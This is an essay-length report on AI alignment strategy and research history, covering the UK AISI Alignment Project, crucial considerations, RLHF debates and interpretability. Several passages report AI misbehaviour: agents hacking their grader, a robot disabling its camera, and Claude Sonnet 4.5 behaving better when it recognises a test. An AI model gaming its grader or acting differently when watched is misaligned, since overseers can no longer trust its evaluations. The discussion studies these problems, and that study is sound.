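The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has revived the argument about academic traction, with far more money behind it. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, pays specialists in other fields to work on alignment. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and gave the fund's total as £27 million. The backers include AI companies, philanthropists and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

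According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power and regular help from an alignment researcher. The number of applications is much stronger evidence of academic interest than a few comments from famous mathematicians, although the money must explain some of that interest.

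AISI designed the programme for people outside the field. The topics include information theory, cryptography, economics, game theory and cognitive science. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the questions by discipline so that specialists can find their own. The official call for applications, also titled *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". In August 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, advertised the project's conference on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check (Irving's *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025).

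Irving gave the reasons in a talk that October, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Well-posed problems motivate scientists, but core concepts in alignment are still vague, and it is often unclear how a piece of research would lead to a benefit. Researchers have put only a few thousand person-years into the whole field, mostly into a handful of approaches. People with different training might therefore find an idea that makes a large class of problems much easier, as happened in cryptography when researchers found mathematical operations that are easy to perform but hard to reverse.

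UK AISI has also tried to keep specialists working on the questions that matter for safety, a problem that troubled MIRI. Its alignment team warned that researchers who can't tell which problems are most critical tend to choose ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. To avoid this, the team starts with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe. It turns the gaps in the sketch into research problems, and AISI looks for experts who could fill them.

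Its main example is debate, a training method based on a game that honest, accurate answers are supposed to win. To rely on debate, a developer would have to show four things: that training has taught the systems to play well, that good play rewards correct answers, that the systems will behave similarly in use, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. The second claim has a known gap, because a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an exponentially long time to refute it. Finding a version of the game that prevents this is a problem in computational complexity, and a theorist can work on it without having a view on superintelligence.

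The team does something similar with human error. It assumes that the people who judge debates are wrong about a small but unknown fraction of questions, and asks whether the rules of debate can be changed so that the system detects when those errors could reverse its answer and reports uncertainty. The team thinks there are now enough problems like these to occupy ten times as many theorists, and that most can be worked on separately. A commenter on the team's post doubted that this approach would work for the largest concepts. For instance, a detailed enough account of systematic human error might grow to include the whole alignment problem and be too hard to formalise in advance.

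The first grants show how broad the invitation was. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. Among other things, they are studying how developers could shape a system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI that judges how reliable information is and checks its own hypotheses. LawZero was already working on safety, so the fund has supported established programmes as well as newcomers.

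A third project is a good test of Dai's old worry about drift. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a method of training neural networks that should give more predictable results. They hope this will let developers steer training towards safer systems. They will also test whether a change to the design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, AI companies could use it to build more capable systems, whether or not the steering works. Dai has since argued that even successful safety research can do harm for a different reason, which concerns how companies decide what to release.

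Irving thinks the project could be worthwhile even if none of its bets succeeds, because evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would matter for policy. This is close to Muehlhauser's claim that technical work answers strategic questions. Sixty failed projects would not be enough to show that alignment is fundamentally hard, because they might have used the wrong approaches. A proof that a whole class of methods cannot work would be much more persuasive, and complexity theorists are well placed to look for one.

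The government had planned a second round for summer 2026. AISI later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues have left to found Resolution. MIRI's newcomers needed time with experienced researchers before they could contribute much, so the results may depend on whether the new specialists keep working on alignment after their grants end.

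## Why strategic questions matter and why progress on them is hard

MIRI chose mathematics over strategy in 2013, and AISI now pays specialists to work on well-posed problems, but neither could avoid strategic questions. Both had to guess how AI would develop and which research would still be useful. If such a guess is wrong, good technical work may go to waste or even do harm.

### Crucial considerations

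A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn people's conclusions about where to direct their efforts, not merely adjust them. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, gives the example of a hiker who is working out exactly which bearing to take and how much water to pour away to travel faster, and then notices that the compass needle has come loose. The calculations are now useless, because the hiker may be walking in the wrong direction.

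The best way to fund AI safety depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, suggests that given good arguments that alignment is very hard, funders could spend a lot on spreading those arguments and getting rivals to cooperate. Given good arguments that it is not very hard, they could try to speed up the countries and companies most likely to use powerful AI wisely. But speeding up even a careful company would be a mistake if alignment is very hard, because it would leave less time to solve the problem.

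Suppose a funder must choose between two policies and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The right policy does 10 units of good and the wrong one does 10 units of harm, so either choice has an expected value of zero. Making the chosen policy twice as effective doesn't help, because it doubles the possible harm along with the possible good. But a study that made the funder right six times in ten would raise the expected value to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units, and certainty would raise it to 10.

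Bostrom suggested working out whether people should want more or less of something before asking how much they could change it. His best guess was that slower progress in computer hardware would be better, since faster chips would bring AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding. Someone who expected another technology to destroy humanity first might disagree. Even an action that looks harmless, such as setting up a mailing list that makes a computer science department run more smoothly, could do harm on balance if its main effect is to speed up AI.

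A study has this kind of value only if it changes what somebody does. It has none if the funder would have backed cooperation anyway or doesn't believe the findings.

### Why the answers keep changing

Bostrom used the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions. One of his examples is whether people who worry about catastrophes should support more funding for nanotechnology:

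1. Yes, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
2. No, because it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and it had better be someone responsible.
4. No, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
5. Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer to finish.
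6. No, because superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so superintelligence should come first.
7. At least don't oppose it, because opposition would alienate the scientists whose help is needed with safeguards.

Every step is reasonable, and there may be more after the seventh. A strategist who has answered every known objection still can't rule out another one that reverses the conclusion, whereas a mathematician can stop after checking each line of a proof.

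Experience usually settles such arguments. Chess players can't think through to the end of a game either, so they look some moves ahead and then judge the position by rough signs, such as how many pieces they have left and how safe their king is. They trust these signs because people have played a huge number of games. Strategists need similar rules of thumb, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation go through the arrival of superintelligence, and if the first attempt goes badly enough, nobody will be able to use what was learned from it.

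The questions also depend on one another. Karnofsky asks whether AI progress will be gradual enough for people to recognise the dangers in time to work on them. If it is, researchers can find faults in one generation of systems and repair them before the next. If progress is sudden, they need methods that work the first time, so alignment is harder in practice. Sudden progress could also give extreme power to whoever is ahead, so it matters more who that is. A researcher who changes their mind about the speed of progress may have to reconsider their answers to several other questions.

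### Disentanglement research

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work of sorting out such questions. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) uses the term for research in an area whose main concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined. Its main benefit is clearer questions that other people can study. Flynn thought Bostrom's work had already produced such questions, and that even a little more progress could create work for dozens or hundreds of researchers and policy specialists.

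The difficulty was finding people who could do disentanglement. Flynn had tried and failed, and had watched more capable people struggle. The skill seemed rare and only loosely related to other talents, and the only good sign of it was having done such work before. Flynn thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once finished, just as readers can appreciate a great novel without knowing how to write one. But a clear argument is easier to recognise than a correct one. For example, every step of the argument about nanotechnology is clear, but at least one must be wrong.

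Flynn concluded that most policy work would have to wait. Nobody knew whether a national AI laboratory or tighter intellectual property law would help, and a law is hard to reverse when a group has just lobbied for it. *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin* gives the case against waiting. Some opportunities to influence policy may last only one to five years, and the strategic questions may never become clear enough. It may be better to start with imperfect policies and learn from the results, since a mistaken policy is probably easier to correct than a mistaken AI design. According to a note now on Flynn's post, Flynn no longer endorses it.

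### Paying for strategic clarity

By 2021 Luke Muehlhauser was leading Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance. MIRI had argued in 2013 that good strategic research was hard to buy, and Muehlhauser still found it hard with far more money to spend. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) lists three obstacles. Few people both cared about the very long-term future and had the right skills. Funders did not know which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm. It was also hard to design projects that would clarify those goals and that outsiders could carry out. Clearer goals would have let Open Philanthropy pay many more people, including some with no interest in the far future, but clarifying the goals required the people it already had trouble finding.

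Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had worked in the field for years. They agreed on very little, perhaps less than a few years earlier, and they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. Disagreement may have increased partly because the field had grown and more people had joined the discussion. Still, Muehlhauser thought strategic clarity had been easier to reach in pandemic prevention.

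Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify strategic questions about AI, with little success. Such research has to be probably correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on. The work Muehlhauser found most informative included forecasts of when powerful AI might arrive and studies of how companies make and supply computer chips. Researchers could base much of this work on data, which is some evidence that strategic questions become more tractable when researchers isolate a part they can measure. But even this work had not made it much clearer which goals to pursue.

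Other researchers tried to map the disagreement. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* received 107 responses from the 229 people contacted in late 2022. It covered each person's overall plan for managing advanced AI and their views on funding 53 possible goals. *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* describes 15 positions, with the assumptions behind each and the actions it recommends. Maps like these can help two people find the assumption they disagree on, but they don't show which person is right.

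Karnofsky listed questions on which a well-argued best guess could redirect large amounts of money and talent. One was which experiments would reveal how hard alignment is. Another was what alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize. An answer would have to describe the result precisely enough that judges could recognise it and nobody could win with something useless.

Karnofsky estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on questions like these, and thought some suitable people were ruling themselves out because they lacked experience or exceptional mathematical ability. He suggested they start with small tests of their fit. After some background reading, they could see whether they managed two hours of focused work on a free day, then try for about 60 hours over four weeks. Those who still felt they were making progress could spend a few months on a rough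 draft arguing for one useful point.

These tests show whether someone can keep working on a vague question, but not whether their conclusions are right. For evidence of ability, Karnofsky relied partly on feedback from others in the field, where few people can judge strategic work. A commenter on the list who was considering grants for this research had met many people who wanted others to try it, but few who had made a substantial effort themselves. The field may have been small both because people had overlooked it and because the work is so hard.

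Karnofsky was sceptical of looking for entirely new crucial considerations. The most influential ones dated from the early 2000s or before, and he knew of no comparable discovery in more than a decade. He also preferred a rough answer to a large question over a careful answer to a small part of it. His example was a report that directly estimated when AI would transform the world. It handled many details badly, but other researchers then studied them. Muehlhauser, by contrast, advised newcomers to gain a lot of experience first or take a narrow question from someone experienced. The two kinds of work can support each other, because a rough overall answer helps researchers see which narrow questions matter.

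### Breaking strategic questions into parts

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 questions for MIRI's Technical Governance Team and other researchers. It groups most of them under four scenarios: an international halt to dangerous AI development, a US government project to build superintelligence first, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It also labels questions that are too vague to be projects, that suit governments or AI companies better, or that researchers can't usefully tackle yet.

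One of the questions they consider especially important is whether governments can control dangerous AI by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. Much existing research on AI governance assumes that they can, so a negative answer would change many people's priorities. Barnett and Scher divide the question into parts, including these:

- Do present restrictions limit China's supply of chips enough, and will smuggling undermine them?
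- How far could better algorithms, stolen models or training spread over many sites weaken control through chips?
- Would it help to stop making new chips, or do people already have enough of them to build something dangerous?
- If controlling chips won't work, should governments concentrate on protecting secret algorithms or keeping track of experts?

A researcher can estimate how many chips reach China or how quickly algorithms improve without having a view on the whole question. Combining the results is harder. The agenda also includes the question of which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt. The answer depends first on what governments want to prevent, which researchers can't settle by measurement. Governments may be able to ignore many small computing sites if they want to prevent only human extinction, but they may have to watch far more of them if they want to prevent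 any disaster that kills millions. Researchers therefore need to know the aim before they can decide what to measure.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that many of their questions are a step or two away from being well-defined projects. They also start from the strategic conclusion that a halt is the most credible way to avoid extinction, and most of their agenda concerns how to make one possible. Someone who expected alignment to be easy would probably rank the questions differently.

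*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, covers problems beyond alignment. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI. Forethought expects it to bring many "grand challenges" faster than human institutions can handle them. Aligned superintelligence could solve some of these challenges, so one strategic question is which ones people should work on now.

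Forethought's argument divides this into two simpler questions: whether the challenge will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and whether there are solutions that will work only if people begin early. Agreements to share power are an example. Rivals have a reason to promise to share while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the winner has much less reason to do so afterwards. Researchers can investigate who would have to sign, how each side could check that the others were complying, and how long similar agreements took to negotiate. But deciding which challenges can wait still requires forecasting the order of events, which people have not been good at.

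### Dai's objection and Ngo's reply

In 2026, Richard Ngo looked back on the history of alignment research and praised the early community around MIRI for its intellectual clarity. Wei Dai objected that this gave too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy, including those at MIRI. According to Dai, MIRI had planned around 2013 to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. If the engineering had succeeded, a mistake by that team about human values might have been impossible to correct. Dai added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been funding this plan.

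Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai pointed to MIRI's earlier statements, the apparent lack of a clear retraction, and a former staff member's account that MIRI had later tried to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI. Another commenter clarified that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards an AI with a limited task instead of one that pursued human values as a whole. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating the extent to which MIRI's strategy was to build such a system itself, and took readers' votes against Dai's claim as a sign that they agreed. Dai considered the evidence strong enough to overcome that doubt.

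If Dai is right about the plan, the objection is serious, because MIRI's staff had thought about AI strategy for longer than almost anyone. If they could make a mistake this large, more research by similar people might only increase those people's confidence in their mistakes. Ngo thought Dai's argument was close to a general scepticism that could count against any plan. Dai replied that scepticism was only a guide to where to look for specific errors. It had led Dai to criticise MIRI's plan when most of the community supported it, and to decide against investing in Anthropic. But a list of errors does not show how often people are wrong, and Dai did not compare MIRI with a group that had done better on equally hard questions.

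Ngo's main reply was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand how agents reason, before anyone spent large amounts of money and computing power on systems they didn't understand. MIRI never completed that step, so it never reached the dangerous part. If it had succeeded, it would have understood agents much better and could have reconsidered its strategy. Ngo contrasted this with the reasoning behind OpenAI. When Sam Altman proposed the company, he argued that someone would build advanced AI anyway and that it would be better if Google were not first. If that reasoning was wrong, OpenAI would already have intensified the race by the time anyone found out.

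The activities around a failed plan can still have large effects, and in MIRI's case some of them may have been harmful. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* doubts that MIRI's plan itself sped up AI, because DeepMind was taking a very different technical approach and probably didn't see MIRI as a competitor. But the commenter thinks there is a strong initial case that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions did. Yudkowsky introduced the investor Peter Thiel to two of DeepMind's founders, and Thiel's venture fund became an early backer of the company.

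Partial success could also have been dangerous. Several readers asked why a deep theory of agents would help with alignment more than with building powerful AI, since scientific ideas often have wider uses than engineering methods. Ngo has intuitions about why it would, but agreed that the argument still had a gap.

### More strategic research, or less reliance on it?

In the funder example, the study was worth 2 units because it made the funder right six times in ten. The study is worth nothing if strategists do no better than chance, and it does harm if it persuades a cautious funder to spend much more on the wrong policy. These risks are a reason to rely less on strategic conclusions, even when they seem convincing. Bostrom similarly advised people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration to avoid hasty actions that can't be undone, and to change their estimates by less than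 a striking new argument seems to justify, because another may soon follow.

One of Ngo's readers went further and argued that the field's clever plans had done worse than simple rules, such as telling the truth and not speeding up dangerous AI. Another replied that people can bend rules to suit themselves, and that they disagree, for example, about whether honesty means never lying or giving others an accurate picture of everything important. A third thought that rules still offer some protection, because a community that has adopted a rule finds it hard to drop, while someone who judges each action by its expected consequences can always find new evidence for doing what they already wanted to do.

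Cautious plans and simple rules still depend on strategy. Someone has to judge which actions are reversible and which research speeds up dangerous AI. Ngo's preference for plans that fail gracefully requires a forecast of what will happen if they fail. Cautious plans also differ, and choosing between them is a strategic question. Ngo considers most work on AI governance likely to backfire and thinks governments could easily carry out even a pause in a harmful way. In governance, Ngo trusts only the aim of building justified confidence between key actors, such as rival AI companies or the United States and China. Barnett and Scher also want to keep options open, but by building the capacity for a global halt before governments agree to use it. They rate the risk that this path leads to lasting bad government as medium, partly because an authoritarian regime could use the same controls.

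The poor record is therefore a better argument for checking strategies than for abandoning the subject. Finding a serious flaw in a specific plan is usually easier than finding the best plan. A critic can notice that a plan leaves human values to one philosopher without knowing the best way to handle superintelligence. Such criticism is most useful before anyone has spent much money. Dai's criticism of MIRI may be a case where this worked, though one case can't show how often critics are right. Criticism can also continue indefinitely. Each step in the argument about nanotechnology exposed a flaw in the one before, so a funder who waited for the objections to stop would never act.

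## Present-day problems as preparation for harder ones

A funder who has to act before anyone has answered the strategic questions can pay for work on current AI systems and hope that it helps with future ones. This choice rests on the prerequisite argument, the claim that an easier problem is worth solving because a harder one depends on it. Researchers cannot yet practise aligning a superintelligence, because none exists, but they can try to make a present-day chatbot follow instructions. In doing so, they may gain skills, build tools or find results that the harder problem will need.

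Amodei gave a version of this argument to the journalist Karen Hao, in a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, Ngo's 2026 post on how alignment research helped to advance AI. He said that nobody knew what human-level AI would look like, so OpenAI's researchers looked for systems that presented some of the same difficulties. If they could handle those, they would be "ready for the bigger leagues". MIRI also made a prerequisite argument, but about skills, when it hoped that doing mathematics would produce strategists.

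### What has to be true

The argument needs three premises. Solving the harder problem must depend on solving the easier one. What researchers learn must transfer to systems much stronger than the ones they studied. And the work must not have side effects that outweigh its benefits, such as helping companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Suppose solving the harder problem is worth 1,000 units of good. If the first two premises hold, finishing the easier problem raises the chance of solving the harder one by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 units. If each premise independently has a 50% chance of being true, the expected benefit falls to 12.5 units. Work that also speeds up AI enough to do 15 units of harm is then a bad choice, though it would be a good one if both premises were certain.

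When companies have commercial reasons to solve the easier problem, a safety researcher who solves it first may achieve little beyond making the solution available sooner. The work is also more likely to have side effects, because companies that want the result will use it.

### Concrete problems and prosaic alignment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by lead author Amodei with Christiano, Chris Olah, John Schulman and two others, focuses on five problems that can be studied in ordinary machine learning and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It might have to learn from people who are too busy to check every job. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

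A researcher could work on any of these problems without holding a view about superintelligence. The problems have also lasted. When OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader in 2026, they were doing much the same thing as the robot with its camera. This is some evidence that the paper picked the right problems, but weaker evidence that solutions will transfer to stronger systems, because a fault can persist in those systems even if the fixes that worked on weaker ones no longer do.

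Christiano gave a reason to expect the repairs to transfer as well. He thought engineers might build advanced AI with roughly today's methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes they will. If they do, the systems that most need aligning will be larger systems of a kind that researchers can already experiment on.

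He was disagreeing with two groups. One thought nobody could do meaningful work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like, which amounts to doubting that work on present-day problems would transfer to later ones. The other, which included several people at MIRI, thought prosaic systems were probably impossible to align without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. This second group accepted that alignment had a prerequisite but thought the prerequisite was theory.

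Ngo criticizes much of what Christiano did next but thinks this forecast was right, since AI has come much closer to human generality without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Progress has also been more gradual than Yudkowsky predicted. Both facts support the prerequisite argument, because researchers have had several generations of similar systems to learn from. But they don't show that the next generation will fail in the same ways as the last.

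### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best test of the argument so far, because safety researchers developed it as preparation for harder problems and companies then put it into their products. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions.

1. People write good answers to a set of sample requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This step alone is called supervised fine-tuning.
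2. The model gives several answers to the same request and people rank them. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts the rankings.
3. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it stood after the first step.

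In the second step, the scores have to fit this formula as closely as possible:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points more than B, it is about 88%. The reward model can then replace the human judges in the third step, which produces far too many answers for them to read.

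Training on human preferences suits goals that people recognise but can't define, such as a clear summary or a polite refusal. It works less well when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who ranks two long programs by how convincing they look may prefer the one whose flaw is better hidden, and training will then produce more programs like it.

### What it was supposed to prepare for

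Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who worked on the method at OpenAI and DeepMind, justified it as a first step towards scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. Around 2018, each proposed a next step. Irving proposed debate, the game that UK AISI's theorists still study. Leike proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge alone. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of a model, and engineers train a new model to imitate the whole team. Repeating this should produce stronger and stronger models. Christiano hoped that if a system that imitates people is safe, a combination of many such systems could be safe too.

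Yudkowsky thought this only moved the hard part of the problem into how the copies interact, and Ngo broadly agrees. A company of honest clerks can still make a decision that none of them would have approved. The objection is that even if one imitator is safe, its safety does not transfer to a large group of them.

The engineering moved much faster than the theory. Researchers first used the method to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT. Meanwhile, Amodei pushed to make OpenAI's models larger, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this inside the company and Irving supported it.

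Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model look things up online. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, recalls Schulman presenting it as alignment work, because a model that could check facts might be more honest. ChatGPT drew on techniques from InstructGPT and, as far as Ngo knows, on much of WebGPT's code. One researcher who had been on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

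The promised next step has mostly not happened. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. Anthropic began to replace human judges with AI systems, which extends supervision but leaves open who checks the judges. Debate has done best, and Ngo grants that it is the only one of the three with substantial theoretical results. But that theory doesn't seem to have come from the work on chatbots, since a complexity theorist could study whether honest debaters win even if InstructGPT had never existed. The engineering does depend on the chatbot work, because training real models to debate requires a way to reward them for persuading a judge.

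### Ngo's charge and Christiano's defence

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that such work advanced AI capabilities under the name of safety, until the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning. The engineering was impressive, but Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done little differently. The same thing happened at three companies. After Irving moved to DeepMind, he started work on its first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said of that work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a direct way to tackle alignment, but Ngo points out that the company first had to build the assistant it then aligned.

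Ngo calls the result "pessimization", the tendency of people to bring about the opposite of what they say they want. The criticism is partly about honesty. Ngo thinks that people who repeatedly undermine their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power, but does not claim to know whether faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

Christiano has defended the work on two grounds. First, he argues that it mattered less to ChatGPT than people think. He believes the product's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, which is roughly the first of the three steps. Second, he argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and left a stock of easy progress unused, which AI strategists call an overhang. In his view, progress would then have been slower at first but more abrupt once people noticed.

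Ngo counters the first defence with OpenAI's own comparison of two models. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Human feedback seems to have made up for a roughly 135-fold difference in size. Ngo also mentions Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that, by Ngo's account, was not trained with human feedback and produced "fairly unhinged outputs".

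How much the comparison proves depends on which large model OpenAI used. Its announcement mentions only a GPT-3 model, but Ngo, citing a chart in the research paper, says this model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result bears directly on Christiano's claim, because both models had supervised fine-tuning and only the small one had the other two steps. If the large model was plain GPT-3, the gap includes the benefit of imitating good answers, so it doesn't show how much the feedback added. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, has also objected that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

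Even on Ngo's reading, raters' preferences are fairly different from what Christiano was discussing. OpenAI might instead have collected far more good dialogues, or released a less polished chatbot that still astonished the public. Sydney is only one product, and it differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Still, a chatbot succeeds largely because people like its answers, which is what the raters measured, and the comparison with Sydney makes it hard to believe the feedback was a minor detail.

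InstructGPT also shows why the dispute is hard to settle by sorting research into two categories. It did more of what its users wanted, which made it both a success for alignment in the ordinary sense and commercially valuable.

The overhang defence is weaker. In the simplest model of progress, earlier work lets people do more later, and Christiano himself has argued that AI's contribution to AI research will grow gradually and compound. For early progress to slow later progress, some other input has to run short. Ngo complains that the limiting factor always seems to be whatever safety researchers have not yet decided to speed up. Computer hardware was the best candidate, but investors responded to ChatGPT and its successors by paying for much more of it. Ngo quotes a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Several people in AI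 safety, including Christiano, also now take seriously the possibility that software improvements alone could cause an explosion in capabilities. If so, using up the spare hardware early brought that explosion closer.

This doesn't prove that RLHF did net harm. If companies had built equally large models with cruder methods of control, the world might be no safer, and Christiano could reasonably say that someone would soon have combined reinforcement learning with human ratings anyway. But at the companies most likely to do so, many of the people involved were also alignment researchers, and some of them reasoned that others would do it if they didn't. Hao makes a similar objection to Amodei's argument about the bigger leagues, which depended on the assumption that human-level AI was coming whatever OpenAI did. Irving, who later left industry for AISI, thinks the case for safety work inside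 companies is often correct, but he was uneasy living with it from day to day.

Holding back also has drawbacks. A member of a research group in Prague replied to Ngo that in early 2023 its staff noticed that language models had no equivalent of scratch paper to reason on, and saw roughly how to provide one. They didn't publish the idea because doing so would have made AI more capable. They got almost no credit for this, and for some years the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. Ngo answered that a small community that did give credit for such decisions would achieve more in the long run.

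The prerequisite argument would be easier to test if people followed Ngo's recommendation to state publicly which beliefs their decisions rest on and to acknowledge when events disprove them. Someone who works on an easy problem as a first step could then name the second step and a date by which it should have begun. A researcher who leads work on scalable oversight at Anthropic offered Ngo a plan of this kind, in which each generation of AI must meet certain conditions before the next. One condition is that the current generation does not take over. Ngo objected that nobody can measure how close a system is to doing that, so the plan would seem to be working until it failed.

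### Reading a network like a program

The leading groups in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, instead began with a very hard goal and have moved towards nearer ones.

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers of other neurons. Researchers can see every number and connection and still not know what the network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network produces its outputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's ambitious form as the hope of reading a network as people read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. With a full description, an auditor could look for a plan to deceive people without waiting for the model to carry it out. Amodei has written of the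 "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could succeed before AI systems become overwhelmingly powerful.

The first obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The Astral Codex Ten blog's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this gains nothing, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

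Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, presented the work on superposition as a foundation for more exciting goals that would come within reach once somebody had solved it. So the ambitious programme relied on a prerequisite argument as well. Its main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Engineers train it to make this total as small as possible:

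reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

The constant λ sets how strongly to favour explanations with few features. Early results on small models were encouraging, and one feature seemed to stand for "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

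### Proxy tasks at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Neel Nanda's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity. It later could not say what it had learned by lowering the error, because nobody knew how low the error needed to be.

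The team now chooses a goal that would help prepare for human-level AI, then finds a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. They had expected, for example, that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but for the most part they did not. The autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The team concluded that the tool had some value, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

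Its leading example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved better when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method.

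Nanda's team takes cases like this as evidence against the premise that safety depends on full understanding. The team expects future models to differ in kind from present ones but can test its methods only on present models, so it does rely on those methods transferring. It warns that a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that openly write that they are about to lie, yet miss strategic deception altogether. Even the Sonnet result needed checking, because interfering with a model's activity may cause bad behaviour as well as reveal it.

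Independent work also supports requiring such checks. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that several popular methods have the same fault and can produce plausible explanations of networks whose connections are still random. An explanation that fits an untrained network equally well is not evidence of what a trained one has learned. The paper's remedy, however, is better statistics, with each explanation tested against explicit alternatives, and a researcher who still wants to understand everything could adopt it.

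### The case for full understanding

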